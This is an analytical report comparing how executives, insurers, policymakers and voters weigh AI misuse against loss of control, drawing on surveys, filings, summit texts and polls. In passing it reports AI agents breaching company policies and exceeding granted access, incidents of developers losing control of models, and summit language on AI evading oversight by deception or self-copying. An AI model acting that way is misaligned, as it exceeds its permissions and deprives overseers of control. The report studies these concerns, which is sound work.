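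IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 technology executives, whose organisations had an average of 54 AI agent incidents in a year, or about one a week. An incident meant anything unintended or harmful that a person had to correct. Executives rated 17% of the incidents as severe, or about nine a year for the average organisation. Severe incidents took more than four hours to contain. A few very large companies could account for much of these averages.

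In the Harris survey, 53% of British CIOs reported a policy breach with effects, compared with 31% across all eight countries. The British sample was probably small, since an earlier Harris survey for Dataiku included 75 British CIOs out of 600, according to Digitalisation World's *UK CIOs grapple with AI Agent control*. If the later survey had a similar proportion, the British figure would have a margin of error of about 11 points. That is too small to explain the 22-point gap, so the British rate is probably higher than the overall rate.

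The reason may have little to do with how the agents behave. A company with strict rules will record more breaches than one with loose rules, even if both use identical agents. The News International suggests that British organisations have a particular problem with governance (how they approve, monitor and correct AI systems). This is also possible, since only 49% of the British CIOs could produce a record of what an agent had done. The headlines also stretched the result by applying it to "UK firms", which include small businesses with no CIO.

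### Slow to stop or impossible to stop

The survey questions closest to loss of control are about how quickly a company can halt an agent. In EY's December survey, 65% of respondents said they could stop an agent or withdraw its access immediately. EMA's question also covered finding the problem, and only 32.2% said they could find and stop it within minutes using automated tools. Another 54.5% needed hours and had to intervene by hand.

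An agent can do a lot of damage in an afternoon, but the delay in switching it off is little evidence of whether it would resist. Companies are often slow because they don't know which agents they have, and they can't switch off an agent they don't know exists, even if it would obey. In the EMA survey, 47% lacked a reliable list of their agents, and 26% of EY's September respondents could not detect unauthorised ones.

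Executives can also find colleagues harder to control than software. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents to EY's September survey knew their organisation had bypassed its own rules to deploy AI faster. Quinn's *Are Tech Leaders Prioritising AI Speed Over Safety?* cites an earlier EY poll of 500 technology leaders, which found that only half of firms let the people in charge of ethics and governance halt unsafe AI projects. According to IBM's release, two thirds of the technology executives it surveyed were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control, and 70% said other teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track. Much of the control these executives lacked was therefore probably over other teams.

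The poll of 500 technology leaders shows how differently businesses and the public can see the risk. EY (2026) defined "autonomous AI" as highly independent systems that can perform any intellectual task at least as well as a human. This is close to what people who fear loss of control have in mind, and 97% of the leaders were making it a priority. Yet the dangers in EY's summary were that 52% of AI projects run by departments lacked formal approval or oversight, and that 45% of executives had seen a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data. The leaders may well have ignored the definition and answered about the agents they already had.

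### Sponsors that sell the remedy

Most of these surveys come from companies that sell related products or services. On 28 September 2026, a day after the "rogue" headlines, LeMagIT's *Agent Management* (2026) reported that Dataiku was preparing to release tools for governing AI. IBM sells AI and consulting, EY advises companies on managing AI, and Cyera sells a product called Agent Guardian.

A survey's wording can benefit its sponsor even when the results are real. Grant Thornton, another accounting and advisory firm, found that 78% of nearly 1,000 American business leaders lacked full confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days, according to Insurance Business' *Widening 'AI proof gap' exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*. That 78% would include managers who were fairly sure of passing. GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds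 Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents While Governance Struggles* covers a similar result, in which only 21% of 3,235 leaders had "mature" governance for agents, though a company could have decent controls and still hesitate to call them mature.

Some announcements also use a correlation as a sales argument. IBM reports that organisations that build control into their AI systems have 25% fewer incidents and 18% higher operating margins. This may be because well-run companies are better at both supervising software and making money.

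Like Allianz and BCG, these sponsors have little commercial reason to ask about AI that nobody can stop. Several also earn money by helping companies adopt agents, and an agent that evaded shutdown would give companies a reason to avoid agents altogether.

Still, commercial interest doesn't explain some of the findings well. In the EMA survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% said they gave agents the minimum access. A leading question could not easily produce that contradiction, since the respondents supplied both answers.

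Journalists reporting on EY's September survey results also blamed different things. In their headlines, Gonzalez blamed staff who bypass the rules, while Geller (2026) blamed the companies' plans (*Companies' AI strategies don't account for their agentic tools*). In its own summary, EY (2026) warned of damage to reputation, cyberattacks and "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use without permission. None of the three presented the agents themselves as the main threat. The reports on the Harris survey did, although both surveys were largely about supervision.

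### What companies tell investors

Executives often answer surveys anonymously. Annual reports carry more legal weight, because American listed companies must use them to describe their material risks, meaning those important enough to affect an investor's decision. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out a risk and is later harmed by it.

The Conference Board and the data company ESGAUGE reported in October 2025 that 72% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed at least one material risk from AI, up from 12% in 2023. The most common was damage to reputation, which 38% disclosed, followed by cybersecurity risk, at 20%. A company might harm its reputation with a biased hiring tool, a chatbot that insults customers or an AI project that fails in public.

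*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), by Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, found the same growth in a wider group of companies. It covered more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 American-listed companies. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. Legal and competitive risks came up most often, though cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI were receiving growing attention. The paper also found that many disclosures were generic.

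The rise is weak evidence that executives became more afraid, because adding a paragraph about AI costs a company almost nothing and gives its lawyers a defence later. Once competitors have included such a paragraph, leaving it out looks careless. The types of risk are more informative than the totals. In both studies, the leading types concern the company's own finances, legal position or reputation. Neither study's main categories include AI that people cannot stop.

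Anthropic's filings ahead of its planned share sale go further than, say, a retailer's warning that a chatbot could embarrass it. In an amended filing of November 2026, Anthropic told investors it had reached a threshold in its own safety policy for AI progress accelerated by AI itself. It said it based this judgement on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had seen from current models. The company was warning that AI could speed up AI development, which would leave everyone less time to check that new systems remain under control.

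This is closer to the public's fear for humanity than anything in the main categories of ordinary filings, but it isn't a prediction that people will lose control. Investors may also like the idea of a company whose product helps to improve itself. The contrast with ordinary filings arises partly because improving AI models is Anthropic's business, while a retailer that buys a model has little to tell its shareholders about how fast such models are improving.

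### What insurers leave out

Insurers have to price AI risk, and some would rather not cover it. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude liabilities linked to AI from companies' policies. W. R. Berkley proposed one exclusion that would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

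An exclusion for any use of AI would apply whether the loss arose because a fraudster hijacked a company's chatbot, a program gave customers the wrong price or an agent ignored an order to stop. The exclusions show that some insurers find AI losses hard to predict, but not which kind of loss worries them most.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could cope with a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company whose agent went wrong, but not with a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. Companies in different countries may use the same AI model, so a fault in it could harm them all on the same day, whereas a fire in one company's warehouse doesn't spread to warehouses in other countries.

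This fear is broader than most of those in the business surveys because the damage would spread beyond one firm. But it is still mainly a fear of malfunction rather than loss of control, since thousands of agents could make the same expensive mistake and all stop when told to.

Other insurers see AI errors as a chance to sell cover. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. For example, it might pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. An insurer can measure that kind of decline and set a premium for it, but would have far more trouble doing so for the risk of an AI system escaping all human control, because there are no past claims to learn from.

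### Closer to the wider fear?

Experience with agents seems to have made some executives more cautious. Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* reports that, in a 2026 Harris survey of 900 chief executives, confidence in deploying agents at scale had fallen from 41% to 31%. In the same survey, 80% thought their own job was at risk if AI failed. That gave them a more immediate reason to be nervous than the possibility of people losing control of AI, though their caution could be a step towards that fear.

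The evidence suggests that companies mostly treat rogue agents as a compliance matter, alongside data protection and expenses. They already saw AI that way before agents became common. In EY (2025), the most common AI risk was breaking AI regulations, at 57%. *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, November 2026) listed agents' permissions, changes to models and measuring AI's value to the business among technology leaders' challenges for 2027. Deloitte's *North American CFOs express concerns about AI governance and risk management* reported that finance chiefs were most concerned about uncertain costs, transparency and managing risks.

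Many managers want to move faster with AI and also control it better. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies. Of these, 87% thought AI projects needed faster approval to stay competitive, and 91% of that group also thought approval and monitoring needed to work better. Among companies that had deployed AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. This category is broad enough to include minor lapses, such as losing a list of passwords.

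None of these surveys reports whether executives who had seen an agent break its limits were more worried about AI's risk to humanity than those who had not. Some may be, since a CIO who spends a weekend undoing an agent's work could easily start to wonder what a more capable one might do, but a questionnaire about audit trails would not have recorded that worry. Treating agents as a compliance matter also helps against the larger danger up to a point, because records, limited access and a working off switch would help with a more dangerous system too. These measures help less if the system can hide what it does or obtain access that nobody gave it.

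Experience with AI agents does not seem to have scared off the companies with better controls. In EY's December survey, 6% of organisations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. Of these, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the rest. For documents sent to regulators, the figures were 46% and 24%. However, the 6% is only about 105 respondents, and bolder companies may have built better controls because they already planned to delegate more.

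## How policymakers describe AI risk

Most surveys of policymakers either rank misuse above loss of control or omit loss of control. Official language has shifted more than the survey results. Governments named both risks at the first international AI summits, in 2023 and 2024, then gave priority to crime and national security in 2025. By late 2026 Britain's prime minister was demanding that humans keep control of AI, while President Trump said that people were warning of things that would never happen.

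### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence of change comes from officials who have little to do with the companies that train the most capable models. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of randomly sampled elected officials from American counties, towns and townships. The surveys covered 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release.

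The survey covered 17 possible effects of AI between 2025 and 2050, and each official rated a random selection of them. Across both waves, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 64% weaker data security. Smaller majorities expected more political polarisation (59%), a higher chance of war between great powers (56%) and a weaker American democracy (53%). Officials were more hopeful about innovation, which 62% expected AI to increase.

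The top three effects often involve misuse, though a careless company can also weaken data security. None of the 17 effects was about loss of control.

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who agreed | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who agreed | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

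The 18-point rise in support for regulation is about three times what chance could easily produce. Support seems to have risen more among Republicans than among Democrats, but that difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' model.

The officials became much more pessimistic about AI's long-run effect, but their expectations about the 17 specific effects did not change significantly. They may have begun to worry about something that was not on the list, and loss of control is an obvious candidate after the warnings of spring 2023. A general change of mood would produce the same pattern. Hatz and colleagues also used the question about 2100 in an experiment, which makes it a less reliable measure than the others, and their corrections for testing many questions at once could have hidden small changes.

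Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of most of AI's effects, but Democrats were more supportive of nearly every policy, from audits of hiring software to rules for AI in sentencing. Stricter data privacy rules had the most support, at 80%, and 72% wanted regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. More than half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any in the next few years.

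### Legislators and their staff

Polls of national legislators are smaller and include even fewer questions about particular dangers. YouGov questioned 108 British members of Parliament in May 2023 for *MP survey 2023* (2023) by Appraise, a network for people who work on AI policy. Appraise reported that 44% were optimistic about AI and 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. With so few respondents, these figures could be off by about nine percentage points.

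Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* also reports that 67% of MPs were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content, 46% disliked the idea of AI deciding credit scores and insurance premiums, and 63% thought society would not share AI's impact evenly. These answers concern misuse, malfunction and structural harm. Appraise, which sponsored the survey, did not list loss of control among the survey's topics. UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023) quotes Appraise's co-founder, James Boyd-Wallis, warning that too much focus on "long-term fear factors" could hide present benefits and risks.

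In a survey published in February 2026, 57% of the congressional aides who answered wanted a combination of federal and state AI regulation, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). Another 37% wanted federal rules alone, as Trump did, according to HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*. These answers don't show whether the aides feared misuse, loss of control or neither.

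Members of Congress rarely answer polls, so a journalist at the news site NOTUS sorted them by their public statements and the bills they had proposed. The resulting article, *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, covers about 256 members in 2026. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15% in each party held the opposite view.

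The journalist called her own method subjective. She originally put a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, but moved them after their offices objected that their views were more nuanced. Members' public statements reflect the positions they want voters and donors to see. The categories also measured attitudes to AI as a whole, and the Democrats she quotes worried about jobs, electricity costs, concentrated wealth and what chatbots tell children, while Republicans talked about China.

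*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a House roundtable in April 2026 at which members' fears varied widely. One Democrat worried that federal workers were giving chatbots sensitive data, and a Republican asked about pornographic images made with a real person's likeness. Another Republican feared that a model might stop American forces from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral, which would be a small loss of control.

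By July 2026, more than 125 British lawmakers had backed a campaign to treat superintelligence as a threat to national and global security (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). They make up less than a tenth of the two Houses of Parliament. The campaign group ControlAI gathered this support by approaching politicians one at a time, not by polling them (*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*). About three of its staff worked directly on lobbying Parliament, and they had no contacts there when they began. Lawmakers who did not back the campaign may have disagreed with it, or may never have read the group's email.

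ControlAI has also influenced what legislators say. Lord Fairfax of Cameron thanked the group for helping him prepare the speech that opened a Lords debate in January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). He called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity and quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". A Commons debate a month earlier focused more on present harms. One MP blamed some of them on simple oversights and others on deliberate misuse, citing the Claude espionage campaign as an example of misuse (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

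### National security officials choose misuse

Of the surveys of policymakers, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing fears of misuse with fears of loss of control. It surveyed 111 American specialists from 30 April to 15 July 2026, and 87% of them worked or had worked for the US government. Each ranked the three greatest threats that AI posed to national security.

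| Threat from AI | Placed in top three |
|---|---|
| Adversaries misusing AI, for example for biological or cyber weapons | 72% |
| Automated disinformation | 51% |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 39% |
| People gradually ceding agency to AI | 39% |

The top two answers are about misuse. The last of the four comes closest to loss of control, but only the passive kind, in which people gradually hand over decisions. An AI system that resisted being switched off would not fit any of the four well.

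Yet the same people gave a median estimate of 33% for the chance that AI "operates outside human control" within ten years, and 87% put it at 10% or more. Their answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would kill more than ten million people by 2050, and most thought human extinction within fifty years less than 1% likely. Many were presumably imagining a loss of control that people would survive and perhaps reverse, and might have counted even one AI agent roaming a company's network for a few days.

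Respondents also ranked their concerns differently depending on whose AI they were asked about. For AI in the American military, their leading worry, which 62% put in their top three, was that it would speed up decisions until human commanders could not keep up. On nuclear weapons, they feared an accident more than an enemy's deliberate act. Officials may rank misuse first when thinking about China or terrorists but worry most about control when thinking about the systems in their own command centres.

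The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, funded the survey, and the researchers recruited participants through their professional networks. People already worried about AI may therefore have been more likely to take part. But the project set out to study loss of control, among other things, so any bias from the funder would probably have favoured that answer, and respondents still chose misuse by a wide margin.

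In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili said that the incidents in which developers lost control of their models all took place after the survey closed and would have influenced the results. The survey is therefore a good baseline for a repeat survey.

### Misuse and loss of control in summit texts

Official documents cover many more governments than the surveys do, but they are a poor guide to what officials privately fear. The host of a summit chooses its theme. Diplomats then negotiate the text line by line, and one government can have a sentence removed, so the final text contains only wording that every signatory could accept.

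Some leaders spoke openly about losing control of AI before the first AI summit. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement to the European Parliament. The following month Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that people need not lose sleep over it.

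Sunak hosted the summit at Bletchley Park that November. The Bletchley Declaration, which the United States, China and the European Union all supported, names both risks in one sentence, as "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control". It then expresses special concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. All three are easier to picture as misuse than as loss of control, so the declaration gives misuse slightly more attention.

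The ministers' statement from the Seoul summit in May 2024 is more detailed. One passage covers AI that helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and another covers AI that evades human oversight by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying itself without permission. The second passage is the fullest description of loss of control in the summit texts discussed here.

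| Text | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Named, with examples | Named in the same sentence |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons | Evasion of oversight, deception, self-copying |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Risks to reliable information | Not named |

The French government called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. The Paris statement deals mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and the public interest. It mentions safety in general terms, and its signatories promise further work on risks to "information integrity", which include disinformation. The United States and Britain refused to sign. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, while the British government complained that the text did not adequately address national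 security. The statement omits loss of control, but because Britain did not sign it, the omission is not evidence of how the British government saw that risk.

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The organisers divided its work into seven themes, most of them about development and access and one about safe and trusted AI. Poorer countries had good reasons to prefer this agenda, since many worried more about being left without AI than about misuse or loss of control. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the summits came to cover a wider range of subjects, and both fears became less prominent.

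Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after Bletchley, but scientists write it, which makes it a useful comparison. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last of which roughly matches structural harm. The first full edition, in January 2025, discussed 13 risks, and the 2026 edition discussed eight. In both, four were forms of misuse and one was loss of control. The scientists kept loss of control on their list when the Paris statement dropped it.

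Counting headings is a crude way to measure concern. Misuse covers separate crimes, such as fraud and cyberattacks, that can each get a heading, while loss of control usually gets only one, however seriously the writers take it.

### From AI safety to AI security

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test the most capable models. In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said the new name reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also announced a new team to study criminal misuse and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, though Kyle maintained that its work would not change.

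That June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He argued that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would focus on demonstrable risks, by which he meant cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and would assess foreign AI systems.

Critics read both changes as a move towards misuse and away from all other risks. Most of the dangers that Kyle and Lutnick listed require a hostile user. The word "demonstrable" also makes loss of control harder to include, because a tester can show that a model helps with a cyberattack today but can't show that a future model will escape.

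In Britain, the critics were right about bias and mostly wrong about loss of control. Two months after the renaming, the institute published RepliBench, which tests whether AI models have the skills to copy themselves onto other computers without human help. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, told Parliament in a written answer in March 2026 that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously and that the institute was researching it.

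The American centre's published work fits the critics' reading better. In September 2025 it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that agents built on them were far more likely than those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker. That evaluation tested a competitor's models for vulnerability to misuse. But the White House's AI plan of July 2025 called for research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work, so American policy still addressed loss of control.

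A list of projects may not show a change in priorities, because an institute can keep one alignment programme while moving most of its staff to fighting crime. Staff and spending figures for each area would be a better measure of its priorities.

The British government continued to describe AI risk in terms of security. In an answer to Parliament in January 2026, Narayan said that the government was optimistic about AI but that advanced systems could bring "serious security risks", a phrase that could cover both terrorists using AI and systems escaping human control. When an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in February 2026 that the 2025 register already listed AI as a chronic risk. The register uses "chronic" for long-term problems, whereas a system that escaped control would be a sudden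 emergency.

### Leaders after the summer of 2026

Before the incidents, the Pentagon had written in its AI strategy of January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues). It accepted that AI might not do what people intend, but judged falling behind to be worse.

Trump went further on 13 September 2026, the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down. Speaking to reporters in Ireland, he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some guardrails were possible but gave no details. He mainly argued that the United States led China and had to stay ahead, "because whoever wins AI wins".

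This combines two separate claims. If the dangers will never arise, a slowdown is unnecessary whether or not America has a rival. If they are real but China would overtake a slower America, whether to slow down depends on how large the dangers are and whether China would slow down too. Superville and Tang report that Trump also thought winning would help deal with the risks. That is more plausible for misuse than for loss of control. A country with better AI could defend itself against hostile users, but a lead over China doesn't by itself keep an American system under American control.

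In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) reports that Trump and his allies saw the industry's warnings as overblown or self-serving. She describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI, and considers major safety laws or global cooperation unlikely before a serious incident.

Some members of Congress evidently took the summer's incidents seriously. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that by early September, lawmakers from both parties were floating proposals in response to fears that developers were losing control of their models. In August, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee had asked OpenAI for a briefing. Legislatures tend to treat an escaped model as a cybersecurity problem because they have committees for cyberattacks but none for runaway AI.

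China's leaders committed themselves to keeping AI always under human control in their Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, well before the incidents. Chinese officials often use the word "controllable" about AI, which can mean either that people can stop a system or that the state can govern its output. The same words may therefore express different worries in a Chinese text and a British one. Garekar describes China as pursuing its own approach to governing AI, although Xi Jinping was due to meet Trump in Washington later in September.

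British leaders changed their language the most. In June 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told London Tech Week that the country was on the verge of something extraordinary and urged technology companies to do more to keep people safe (Moore, 2026, *Keir Starmer says the UK is “on the precipice of something truly extraordinary”*). His successor, Andy Burnham, gave the AI minister a seat at cabinet meetings. On 15 September, two days after Trump's remarks, the newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reported that Burnham had welcomed AI developers' new attention to the risks.

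A week later Burnham said that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). Narayan, by then AI minister, urged countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). Stronger defences would help against both a criminal using an AI agent and an agent acting without human instruction, so Narayan did not have to choose between the two risks.

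The government had not settled the choice either. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found that the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. Burnham was clearer on 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs that nations must rally behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

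It is unclear how far the incidents caused this change, because Britain also changed prime minister that summer. Burnham may have been more worried about AI than Starmer, and ControlAI had been lobbying Parliament for more than a year. The principle is also easy to support, because it commits nobody to a particular rule. Even an official who thinks misuse is the greater danger can agree that humans should stay in control.

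## Public support for AI rules, and how much voters care

About eight in ten Americans want their government to make sure AI stays under human control, and 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies even if development slows. But few voters rank AI among the issues that matter most to them. In the midterm elections of November 2026, data centre construction was the AI issue that most clearly affected votes, and there is hardly any sign that people voted out of fear that humans would lose control of AI.

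### From worry to a vote

Voters who worry about AI put pressure on politicians only if they also want something done about it and care about that more than about most other issues. A nurse in Ohio may tell a pollster that runaway AI frightens her, but politicians can ignore this until she wants action, such as a law requiring an off switch. Even then, a candidate can keep her vote by promising cheaper medicine instead if that matters more to her.

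A voter also needs some trust in whoever would carry out the law. If she expects officials to mishandle it and companies to evade it, she has little reason to fight for it. Finally, the candidates on her ballot have to disagree about it. If both promise an off switch, or neither mentions AI, her vote can't reward or punish anyone. Politicians sometimes act before these conditions are met, because they expect to lose votes over a public worry later.

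### Support depends on the alternatives

In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 91% of Americans thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. "Guardrails" could mean almost anything, so this result is not very informative. On a more specific question, only 9% opposed requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

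That wording seems to test whether people would make a sacrifice for safety, but most already think AI is developing too fast, so slower development would not be a sacrifice for them. In the AP-NORC poll, which questioned 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, the Associated Press reported.

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that asked a harder question by mentioning a possible drawback of caution, losing ground to China. Eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to AI, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Most voters therefore supported caution even when the question mentioned a drawback, though few people like to choose against being careful.

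Support falls when the measure is tougher or when people can choose a milder one, as the table shows with results from Quinnipiac and four other surveys. Two of the four are the Rutgers survey of 5,154 adults and the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025). *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), published by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), published just before the midterms, reports a newer Bryson Gillette poll of 1,000 registered voters.

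| Measure | Support | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 86% | AI Policy Institute |
| Independent safety standards, even if development slows | 86% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies show they can control it | 82% | AI Policy Institute |
| An immediate pause until AI is proven safe | just under two thirds | Future of Life Institute |
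| Strict regulation (25% preferred minimal regulation) | 59% | Rutgers |
| No building of superintelligent AI by companies | 58% | Mousicos |
| Stopping development of powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development and let people pick only one, which may explain why the 30% is lower than support for a pause a year earlier. Another 47% chose slowing down, and the remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. Many people apparently accept a pause when a pollster suggests one, but prefer a slowdown when that is also available. That month, CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

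The Future of Life Institute survey also found that nearly three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third must have supported both this and an immediate pause. They may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, or approved of anything that sounded cautious.

The AI Policy Institute's highest figures have a similar weakness, because they come from asking people whether they agree with a statement. Some respondents agree with nearly any reasonable statement, and few people would object to an off switch. But the institute also had voters choose among policies, and mandatory safety standards won every time they were an option. Respondents' tendency to agree can't inflate that result, though the institute did pick the competing policies.

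### What people mean by human control

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

This is broad support for preventing loss of control, if respondents understood "human control" that way. Many may instead have meant that people should make important decisions about other people. Rutgers found that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI decide alone who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Someone might want human control over such decisions without imagining that AI would resist being switched off. The AI Policy Institute's wording was clearer, and 84% agreed that Congress should make sure the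 risk of losing control of AI is addressed.

Support for these rules doesn't show whether people fear misuse or loss of control more, since they can want protection from both. An off switch would also be useful against a criminal's AI agent, and independent standards could cover both dangers. The support is therefore consistent with Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans worry about humans using AI for harm.

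### Party and pace

Republicans and Democrats disagree more about AI when a question touches on the government's record. 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans supported the off switch, and 62% and 57% supported strict regulation. But when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in summer 2026 whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said yes. Trump was in office, so respondents could also use that question to judge his administration.

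Support for regulation has also persisted even as Republicans overtook Democrats in their confidence in AI. In Rutgers' surveys, Democrats were more confident than Republicans in late 2024 but less confident by August 2026 (44% against 56%). Majorities of both parties still wanted strict rules.

Polls on the pace of AI show no clear trend. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that six in ten registered voters in early 2026 thought the country was adopting AI too quickly. In May, an Economist/YouGov poll found that 71% thought development was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in September was 64%. The three pollsters worded their questions differently and used different samples, so the rise and later fall mean little.

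The Fox and AP-NORC polls also differ on age. In the Fox poll, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say that AI was moving too quickly. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or over. Young Americans grew warier of AI during these years, but the Fox question was about the use of AI and AP-NORC's was about its development. Older people could be more bothered by AI already in use, while younger people worry more about what companies will build next.

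### The voters who expect extinction and rank other issues higher

Jain's survey for The Argument gives the best measure of the gap between how many voters worry about AI and how many make it a priority, because it asked the same 3,008 registered voters about both. It found that 27% called extinction from AI likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

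| Per 100 voters | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called extinction from AI likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Did not call it likely | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Voters who thought AI would probably cause human extinction were barely more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading political issue. About 7% of them (2 of 27) put AI in their top two issues, compared with about 5% of the others (4 of 73). The original percentages are rounded, so there may be no real difference between the two groups.

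Four out of six voters who gave AI priority did not call extinction likely. They were presumably thinking of jobs, electricity bills or something else. The remaining two in a hundred voters may also have chosen AI for one of those reasons.

People may call extinction from AI "likely" yet rank it below other issues partly because they can give that answer without having to defend it or act on it. Someone who expected AI to end humanity in her lifetime might reasonably stop saving for a pension, and very few people seem to have done that. Some respondents may use "likely" to mean "quite possible", or to show that they dislike AI companies. In Rethink Priorities' earlier survey, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction was about 1%, which suggests that many people consider it much less likely when they have to give a number.

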